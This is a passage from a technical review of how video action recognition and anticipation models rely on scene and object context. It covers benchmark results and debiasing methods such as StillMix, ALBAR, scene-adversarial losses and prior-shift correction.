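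Bae and colleagues report that MASH-VLM outperforms existing models on their test. But the separation between spatial and temporal tokens is incomplete. The temporal tokens include a CLIP summary of each whole frame, which will usually contain the scene, and the model can still use both kinds of token when it generates the answer. Separating the tokens also doesn't remove any link between snow and skiing that the language model learned from text.

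Abdullah, Azad and Rawat (2026), in *Learning to Deny*, made a harder version of this test, with people and objects present but the action missing. Some clips show only the usual setting, such as a person near a piano who isn't playing. Others show a different activity in the same setting, such as basketball players who dribble and pass but never dunk. The models choose among 11 descriptions, including the missing action and "None". The results below are for 3,549 clips without the action and 675 with it:

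| Model | Correct when the action is absent | Correct when it is present |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL, 3 billion parameters | 19.8% | 92.3% |
| Qwen2.5-VL, 7 billion | 25.1% | 95.4% |
| Qwen2.5-VL, 72 billion | 45.7% | 97.6% |
| VideoLLaMA3, 2 billion | 25.4% | 93.6% |
| VideoLLaMA3, 7 billion | 51.5% | 96.0% |
| Ovis2.5, 9 billion | 34.1% | 97.5% |
| Ovis2.5, 9 billion, with reasoning | 40.4% | 96.7% |
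| Kimi-VL | 29.6% | 94.7% |
| Kimi-VL, with reasoning | 20.9% | 96.7% |
| GPT-4o mini | 21.5% | 90.1% |

VideoLLaMA3 (7 billion parameters) scored best of all the models tested on clips without the action, but it was still wrong on almost half of them. Reasoning before answering helped Ovis2.5 but hurt Kimi-VL. Most of these models date from 2024 and 2025, so the newest systems may do better.

Here, size helped the Qwen models. The largest was right more than twice as often as the smallest when the action was absent, but the larger InternVL3 made almost as many background errors as the smaller one. Pasted videos require a choice between two actions that both have some visual support, whereas the right answer on these clips is presumably "None", which a larger model may simply choose more often.

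For the same reason, the low scores don't measure reliance on context alone. Abdullah and colleagues note that such models tend to agree with whatever a question suggests. A model that never chose "None" would answer incorrectly on every clip without the action and lose no points on the others, regardless of what it had learned about pianos. Testing models on unrelated videos with the same answer options would help separate the two causes.

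If someone is standing at a whiteboard with a marker but not writing, "writing on board" is the wrong label for what they are doing now, but it may be the best prediction of what they will do next. A conflict test for anticipation would therefore need clips labeled with the action that follows, including enough in which the scene suggests a different action.

### Videos that differ only slightly

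Another way to limit the help from context is to compare actions that share a setting. In *VideoNet*, Yadav, Salehi and colleagues ask models whether a clip shows a named action, with half the correct answers yes and half no. They cover 1,087 specialised actions, from skateboarding tricks to crochet stitches. The "no" clips show closely related actions. For example, an alley-oop dunk is paired with a put-back dunk because the scene would make a free throw too easy to distinguish.

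GPT-5 scored 71.5% with the video and 66.0% with only its middle frame, where guessing gives 50%. A single frame was therefore enough for about three quarters of its advantage over guessing, though some of that may have come from the person's posture, which the frame also shows, rather than from context. Seeing the movement added only 5.5 points on actions chosen to look alike. People without expertise scored 69.1% and improved by 13 points after seeing three examples, while the models improved by only two or three.

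Computer-generated video lets researchers change the background without leaving pasted edges. *Identifying Ethical Biases in Action Recognition Models* (2026) rendered each action in an autumn park, a grey plaza and a bright stadium, then tested five recognition models. The background made little difference for jogging and cartwheels but a large difference for golf and celebrating. In the park, models tended to give a few answers, such as golf, whatever the person was doing.

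### Frozen encoders in the kitchen

Researchers test pretrained encoders on anticipation by freezing their weights and training only a small classifier, called an attentive probe, on labelled videos from EPIC-KITCHENS-100. The encoder receives a clip that ends one second before the action and turns it into features for each part of the picture. The probe learns which features to weight most heavily and predicts the verb, the noun and the action.

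The table gives mean top-5 recall on the validation videos. The first two models are earlier systems built for anticipation, and the other four are frozen encoders with a probe.

| Model | Parameters | Verb | Noun | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InAViT | 160 million | 51.9% | 52.0% | 25.8% |
| PlausiVL | 8 billion | 55.6% | 54.2% | 27.6% |
| V-JEPA 2 | 1 billion | 63.6% | 57.1% | 39.7% |
| V-JEPA 2.1 | 1 billion | 63.6% | 56.2% | 38.4% |
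| V-JEPA 2.1 | 2 billion | 64.3% | 59.9% | 40.8% |
| VANE | 1 billion | 65.7% | 67.6% | 45.5% |

(The hidden test set contains different videos, so these numbers aren't comparable with the 27.95% of this year's winning challenge entry.)

VANE, published this month, has the highest score. Yao and colleagues suggest that predicting the next frame teaches an encoder how events unfold. The results also fit a simpler explanation, that much of the improvement in anticipation comes from recognising objects more accurately. Compared with V-JEPA 2, VANE gained 10.5 points on nouns but only 2.1 on verbs. It was also 2.9 points better at classifying ImageNet photographs, but only 0.4 better on Something-Something and 0.4 worse on Diving48, where movement matters most. Better object recognition would help a model that depends on context at least as much as one that doesn't.

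Yao and colleagues compared next-frame prediction with V-JEPA 2.1's method using the same pretraining data and target features, and next-frame prediction still did better. But the comparison used smaller encoders and didn't test kitchen anticipation, so it can't show what caused the gain in kitchen anticipation. Higher resolution also helps. *V-JEPA 2* reports 1.7 points more recall with larger images, perhaps because small objects are easier to see.

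Jun, Nguyen-Truong and colleagues (2026), in *How You Move Tells What You'll Do*, also found that object recognition matters most on this benchmark. Giving a model the true future path of the wearer's head, which no real system would have, raised action recall only from 37.8% to 38.6%. They attribute the small gain to the benchmark's many uncommon objects, which future head movement does little to help identify.

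They also measured how V-JEPA 2.1 represents clips from Ego-Exo4D, a collection of skilled activities. The similarity below is the cosine between the average features of two clips, where 1 means identical direction:

| Pair of clips | Mean similarity |
|---|---|
| Neighbouring clips, same recording | 0.975 |
| Distant clips, same recording | 0.964 |
| Same action, different recordings | 0.944 |
| Random clips, different recordings | 0.886 |

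Two clips from the same recording were more alike than two clips of the same action from different recordings. The features therefore describe the setting, the person and the camera more strongly than the action. Information about the setting is easily available to a probe, but this doesn't show that the probe relies on it, because it can learn to use the smaller differences that separate actions.

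Large-scale pretraining should make detection failures rarer, but it is less likely to prevent association failures, because the probe still learns the link between a mug and "open fridge" from its labelled training videos.

Neither Yao and colleagues nor Jun and colleagues report separate scores for unseen kitchens, and neither removed context objects from the videos. VANE's pretraining data included the EPIC-KITCHENS training videos, so the encoder may have been trained on footage of some of the validation kitchens from other days. A direct test would be to train the same probe on V-JEPA 2 and VANE, then erase an object that the person isn't about to use and count how often each model's prediction changes.

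## Can the reliance be reduced, and at what cost?

Researchers can train recognition models to rely less on scenes and objects. The better methods do this by making the model use movement instead, and they lower ordinary accuracy by about one percentage point or less. The input to an anticipation model doesn't include the movement of the action it has to predict, so the same methods would probably lower its accuracy more.

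### Penalising scene information

A network that has learned to recognise baseball fields might label a man singing on one as playing baseball. To prevent this, Choi, Gao and colleagues trained a video network on about 76,000 Kinetics clips with two additions to the usual loss (*Why Can't I Dance in the Mall?*, 2019).

The first is a scene classifier that tries to name the place from the network's features $G(x)$. Kinetics has no scene labels, so a network trained on Places-365 supplies a probability $p_m$ for each type of scene $m$. The scene classifier's error is

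$$L_{\text{Adv}}=-\mathbb{E}\sum_m p_m\log f_S(G(x))_m .$$

The scene classifier $f_S$ learns to make this error, $L_{\text{Adv}}$, small, while the video network learns to make it large and still name the action correctly. The video network therefore minimises $L_{\text{CE}}-\lambda L_{\text{Adv}}$, where $L_{\text{CE}}$ is the usual loss for wrong actions and $\lambda$ is 0.5. If the scene classifier can recognise a baseball field from the features, training pushes the video network to change them.

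For the second addition, Choi and colleagues covered every detected person with the frame's average colour and trained the network to be undecided about what remained. If $q_k$ is the probability it gives to action $k$ in a masked video, it maximises the entropy

$$L_{\text{Ent}}=-\mathbb{E}\sum_k q_k\log q_k .$$

With 200 actions, entropy is highest when each has a probability of 0.5%, so a network that sees a pool but no swimmer should give swimming no higher a probability than any other action. The entropy loss also discourages the network from using objects, since a dog stays visible when a mask covers its owner. The scene loss works only on types of place, and Choi and colleagues leave objects to future work.

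The scene classifier's accuracy fell from 29.7% to 2.9%, where guessing gives 0.3%. This may overstate how much scene information disappeared, because the network had apparently learned to fool that particular classifier and a new one might recover more. The researchers then fine-tuned the network on three other datasets:

| Dataset | Ordinary pretraining | With both losses |
|---|---|---|
| HMDB51 (short clips of 51 actions) | 53.6% | 56.7% |
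| UCF101 | 83.5% | 84.5% |
| Diving48 | 18.0% | 20.5% |

The relative gain was smaller where the scene was a better clue to the action, with a correlation of −0.90 across seven test splits. But six of those splits come from two datasets, so this is nearly a comparison of three data points.

The paper doesn't report the effect on Kinetics itself. Li, Liu and colleagues (2022) tested this later in *Mitigating and Evaluating Static Bias of Action Representations*. On Kinetics-400, the two losses lowered ordinary accuracy from 71.1% to 70.0% with one network and from 74.0% to 72.2% with another. On videos with replaced backgrounds, accuracy changed by less than a point in either direction, so the method had almost no benefit in this test.

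### Altering the training videos

Several methods cut the people or moving regions out of training videos and paste them onto other backgrounds. This breaks the link between a grassy field and the action "disc dog". But a dog running beside its owner also moves, so methods that cut out moving regions will paste the dog onto the new background too.

Li and colleagues built two tests to find out which cues a model still uses:

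- SCUBA keeps the foreground of a test video, mainly the people, and replaces the background with a photograph of another place, a computer-generated picture or wavy stripes. High accuracy means that the model doesn't need the original background.
- SCUFO repeats a single frame of a SCUBA video, so that nothing moves. A correct answer must then come from how the foreground looks, such as clothing, equipment or posture. Low accuracy is better here.

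They also report contrasted accuracy, the share of videos that a model gets right in SCUBA and wrong in the matching SCUFO clip.

Their own training method, StillMix, starts with a second network that learns to name actions from single frames. The frames on which it is most confident go into a bank, because they probably contain strong static cues. During training, StillMix overlays a frame $z$ from the bank on every frame of a video $x$ and keeps the video's label:

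$$\tilde x=\lambda x+(1-\lambda)\,\text{Tile}(z).$$

Here $\text{Tile}(z)$ is the still frame repeated for the length of the video, and $\lambda$ is a random mixing weight. For example, StillMix might overlay a faint image of a border collie on a video of someone raking leaves and keep the label "raking leaves". It also overlays the same image on videos of other actions, so the image stops being a useful clue. RCORE, the method from the drawer study, also blends in still frames, but it uses them to imitate missing verb-object pairs. StillMix doesn't require anyone to list or remove the misleading cues, and it adds about 8% to the training time.

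These are the results for one network on Kinetics-400. ActorCutMix and FAME swap backgrounds. The last column, calculated from the published scores, is the share of correct SCUBA answers that the model also gets right from the still frame.

| Training | Ordinary videos | SCUBA | SCUFO | Contrasted accuracy | Also right from still frame |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual | 74.0% | 41.7% | 18.2% | 25.9% | 38% |
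| Scene and masked-person losses | 72.2% | 42.3% | 21.5% | 24.5% | 42% |
| ActorCutMix | 74.0% | 45.7% | 19.4% | 28.6% | 37% |
| FAME | 73.8% | 48.8% | 21.3% | 30.0% | 38% |
| StillMix | 73.9% | 44.1% | 5.5% | 39.4% | 11% |

Swapping backgrounds improved accuracy on new backgrounds but left the models vulnerable to static cues in the foreground. ActorCutMix and FAME raised accuracy on the still frames in ten of twelve comparisons across three datasets and two networks. Li and colleagues conclude that part of the methods' improvement comes from relying more on the foreground. The last column suggests a milder interpretation for this network, because the share of answers available from a still frame hardly changed. Either way, these methods would do little to reduce reliance on a cue like the border collie if the dog counts as foreground.

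StillMix reduced that share to 11% while barely reducing ordinary accuracy, although FAME did better on new backgrounds. The paper's most realistic test is ARAS, a set of 1,038 unedited videos of actions in rare settings. StillMix raised accuracy on ARAS from 60.2% to 62.5%, which is about 24 more correct videos.

### Training the network to fail on still frames

Fioresi, Dave and Shah (2025), in *ALBAR*, use still frames more directly. For each training clip $x$, they make a motionless clip $\bar x$ by repeating one of its frames, then train the same network to fail on it. If $p$ and $\bar p$ are the network's predictions for the two clips and $y$ is the correct action, the loss is

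$$L=L_{\text{CE}}(p,y)-\omega_1L_{\text{CE}}(\bar p,y)+\omega_2\sum_k\bar p_k\log\bar p_k+\omega_3\lVert\nabla_{\bar x}F(\bar x)\rVert_2 .$$

The first term rewards the right answer on the moving clip, and the second penalises it on the motionless one. With only these two terms, the network avoided the penalty by recognising the action from the still frame and then confidently predicting a different one. It scored 0.00% on SCUFO, where guessing among 51 actions gives about 2%. The third term prevents this by pushing the network towards equal probabilities for all actions. The fourth keeps training stable by making the network's output $F$ less sensitive to small changes in the motionless clip.

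On HMDB51, ordinary accuracy fell from 73.9% to 72.8%, and accuracy on new backgrounds rose from 43.9% to 53.5%. Contrasted accuracy rose from 27.8% to 53.2%, compared with 40.3% for StillMix.

Contrasted accuracy overstates ALBAR's benefit, because ALBAR trains the network to fail on motionless clips like those in SCUFO. A network could learn to do this and still rely on a context object, such as a dog, whenever something moves. On Kinetics-400, ALBAR lowered SCUFO accuracy from 20.3% to 0.1% but raised SCUBA accuracy only from 43.0% to 44.8%, while StillMix raised it to 45.8%. ALBAR's 0.1% is also below the 0.25% expected from guessing, which suggests that the network can still recognise some of the cues it has learned to avoid.

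A conflict test gives better evidence. Li and colleagues took HMDB51 videos with striped backgrounds and added a motionless figure from a video of another action. The scores below come from both papers. The ALBAR row shows results for the version that repeats a randomly chosen frame.

| Training | Striped background | With a motionless figure added |
|---|---|---|
| Usual | 41.4% | 36.6% |
| ActorCutMix | 43.7% | 37.0% |
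| FAME | 45.8% | 39.6% |
| StillMix | 49.7% | 47.4% |
| ALBAR | 50.1% | 49.8% |

The figure lowered the usual network's score by almost five points and the scores of the two that swap backgrounds by more than six, but it hardly affected ALBAR's. So ALBAR makes the network less dependent on static objects in moving videos. But none of these tests shows whether a moving object, such as a dog trotting past someone who is raking leaves, would mislead the network.

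The tests can also retain the cue they are supposed to remove. Fioresi and colleagues found that the UCF101 version of SCUBA cut people out with rectangles, which left, for example, snow around a skier. They made a new version that used tight outlines instead. A network with the usual training scored 42.3% on the old version and 18.8% on the new one. StillMix beat ALBAR on the old version, with a contrasted accuracy of 54.9% against 47.9%, but fell slightly behind on the new one (24.4% against 26.2%).

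### Changing which objects go with which actions

Another remedy is to keep the usual loss and change the data. A child who hears "cutting" only when someone cuts an apple can't tell whether the word means the apple or the action. Hearing it when someone cuts meat or paper too shows that it means the action. Tsutsui, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Action Recognition based on Cross-Situational Action-object Statistics*, tested whether the same variety of objects helps a recognition network.

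The researchers selected five actions and 30 objects from Something-Something so that every action occurred with every object in at least ten clips, which let them choose which pairs to use in training. They called an object "common" if it appeared with all five actions in training and "unique" if it appeared with only one. Each training set normally had 375 clips, and ten objects never appeared in training. The researchers drew ten training sets for each design and averaged the results.

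When every training object was unique, the network did well when actions appeared with the same objects as in training. It did worse with objects it had never seen, and worst with objects that had appeared in training with a different action. An unseen object has no learned link to a wrong action, so the extra errors on the last group suggest that such links caused mistakes.

Adding common objects helped more than adding unique objects, which helped only when there was just one common object. Accuracy on unseen objects rose with up to three common objects, then levelled off. Four common objects with 375 clips gave better results than one with 750, so variety mattered more than doubling the data. With 125 clips, the number of common objects made no clear difference.

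For disc dog, this suggests collecting videos of border collies on walks and at the groomer's, and of other breeds catching discs. More videos of border collies catching discs would add little.

Accuracy on familiar objects fell as the number of common objects grew. Tsutsui and colleagues explain that the network then has more combinations to learn. The method is also better suited to movements that people can perform with almost any object. A kitchen dataset can't contain every pair of action and object, because some, such as peeling a mug, don't occur. If one did contain every pair equally often, an anticipation model would learn that seeing an onion on the counter doesn't help predict cutting, which isn't true in most kitchens.

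### Using the order of actions

A method can give the model other evidence that varies less from home to home, instead of weakening a cue. SeqDG, the method in *Domain Generalization using Action Sequences for Egocentric Action Recognition*, uses the order of actions. People in kitchens that look quite different open the fridge, take the milk, open the lid and pour. The paper counts 1,852 sequences of up to five actions that recur across kitchens in EPIC-KITCHENS-100.

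SeqDG takes clips of five consecutive actions and classifies the middle one. During training, it also learns to reconstruct the middle clip's features from the other clips, with help from written descriptions. It sometimes replaces a training clip with one of the same action from another kitchen, which changes the room but keeps the order of actions.

The test videos came from other kitchens or from the same kitchens several years later. Accuracy on complete actions rose from 18.2% to 20.6%. Noun accuracy rose by 3.2 points and verb accuracy by 2.7. The paper suggests that noun accuracy rose more because people often keep using the same object, for example when they wash, peel and cut an apple.

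SeqDG doesn't seem to make the model less dependent on a familiar kitchen, however. The paper reports results for both kinds of kitchen when the model uses only colour frames and sound:

| Model | Familiar kitchens | New or later kitchens | Share of accuracy kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single clips | 31.1% | 14.8% | 48% |
| SeqDG | 36.1% | 16.9% | 47% |

Using the sequence gave about the same relative improvement in both. An anticipation model would also gain less from it, because SeqDG takes as input the action itself and the two actions that follow, while only the two earlier clips would be available before the action starts.

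### Dynamic Context Removal

*Learning to Anticipate Future with Dynamic Context Removal* (Xu, Li and Lu, 2022) uses "context" mainly to mean the frames between the observed video and the action, so the "removal" in its title does not refer to removing context objects. At four frames a second, a one-second gap contains four such frames.

In this stage of training, the model sees each of the four frames with probability $T_e$, which starts at 1 and falls as the model gets better at predicting the features of hidden frames. The task thus starts easier and gradually moves toward the one used in testing, where all four frames are always hidden.

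With one set of image features, the method reached a mean top-5 recall of 16.1% for actions on the EPIC-KITCHENS-100 validation videos. Recall was 15.2% when training never included the gap frames, and only 6.5% when it always included them, because the model had learned to depend on frames that were missing in the test.

The onion and the mug stay in the picture throughout, so there is no particular reason to expect the method to reduce reliance on them. On the older EPIC-KITCHENS test, Xu and colleagues' model predicted 17.7% of actions correctly in seen kitchens and 10.9% in unseen ones. It kept 62% of its accuracy in unseen kitchens, a similar share to TempAgg and a smaller one than Ego-OMG.

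A brief search found no anticipation method designed to reduce reliance on misleading objects. Ego-OMG comes closest, since its graph ignores the background.

### Keeping the cue and correcting it

A model can also keep a context cue in a more general form. EgoZAR, the recognition method in *Egocentric zone-aware action recognition across environments* (2024), replaces what a model has learned about zones in particular kitchens with a description less tied to those kitchens. The model can then use the fact that people wash things at sinks without depending on how one family's sink looks. In the SeqDG paper's comparison, EgoZAR raised action accuracy in new kitchens from 19.4% to 20.3%.

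*Trends in Motion Prediction Toward Deployable and Generalizable Autonomy* (2025) describes a method for forecasting where people and vehicles will move that instead subtracts the influence of the surroundings. The model gets a blank or random past path in place of the real one. Whatever it still predicts must come from the environment, so the method subtracts that from the original prediction. For action anticipation, this would remove the valid cues along with the spurious ones.

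A much simpler correction works when only the frequencies of the actions have changed. Let $x$ be what the model sees and $y$ the next action. If each action still looks the same beforehand, $P(x\mid y)$ is unchanged, and Bayes' rule gives

$$P_{\text{new}}(y\mid x)\;\propto\;P_{\text{old}}(y\mid x)\,\frac{P_{\text{new}}(y)}{P_{\text{old}}(y)} .$$

To account for changes in how common actions are, we can multiply each action's predicted probability by the ratio of its new frequency to its original frequency, then rescale the probabilities to add up to 100%. This doesn't change the predictions on the original data, where every ratio is 1, so accuracy there stays the same.

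In the border collie example with three equally common activities, the model assigns disc dog a probability of 83% when a collie is visible, and the other two activities 8% each. If dog-walking becomes 100 times as common as the others, its probability is multiplied by 100 relative to the other two. The table also shows a dog sports event that adds agility and flyball, with all five activities equally common.

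| Next activity | Original model | Corrected for common dog-walking | Sports event, true probability | Sports event, corrected model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disc dog | 83% | 9% | 45% | 83% |
| Dog-walking | 8% | 90% | 5% | 8% |
| Dog-grooming | 8% | 1% | 5% | 8% |
| Agility | no output | no output | 20% | no output |
| Flyball | no output | no output | 25% | no output |

The correction handles common dog-walking exactly, since Bayes' rule applied directly also gives $0.50/5.55$, or 9%. (The earlier figure of 8% included agility and flyball, which are too rare in that setting to matter much.)

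The correction doesn't help at the sports event. The three activities the model was trained on are still equally common relative to one another, so the correction leaves disc dog at 83% when it should be 45%. For agility, both $P_{\text{old}}(y)$ and the model's probability are zero, so the formula divides zero by zero. Fixing this requires adding the missing activities to the model and training it on videos of them.

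The correction also requires the new frequencies and a model whose probabilities were already accurate. Temperature scaling worked much less well across datasets for the pedestrian models, which suggests that this accuracy is hard to achieve.

### What removing context would cost before the action starts

ALBAR lost only about one point of ordinary accuracy on HMDB51 because the model could still use movement. Fioresi and colleagues acknowledge that their method assumes no static information is useful. In anticipation, most of the information available to the model is static, and extra frames helped only slightly in the single-frame experiments. A penalty for predicting the next action from a still frame would therefore discourage the use of nearly all the available information.

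No study seems to have removed objects from an anticipation model's input and retrained it. Xu and colleagues provide an indirect estimate, because they trained separate models on different kinds of input. These are mean top-5 recalls on EPIC-KITCHENS-100:

| Input | Verb | Noun | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour frames | 31.0% | 31.1% | 14.6% |
| Optical flow (motion only) | 25.9% | 17.6% | 8.4% |
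| Object detector's probabilities | 22.2% | 24.2% | 9.7% |

The model's action recall was 42% lower with motion alone than with colour frames, and most of the loss was in predicting nouns. A list of the objects in each frame, without their positions, predicted actions better than motion did. The motion input, optical flow, still shows the outlines of moving objects but removes the colour and texture of everything, including the hands. Losing object information alone could therefore reduce recall by more or less than 42%.

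How much accuracy a model loses by ignoring a cue depends on what other evidence it has. In the border collie example, with three equally common activities and no other evidence, a model that uses the breed is right 48% of the time, and one that ignores it is right 33% of the time. If border collies then become as rare in disc dog as in the other two activities, the first model's accuracy also drops to 33%. Ignoring the breed would then make it less overconfident but no more accurate. In the coffee example, ignoring the mug would improve accuracy in the new homes, but only because the person's movements predict the next action just as well.
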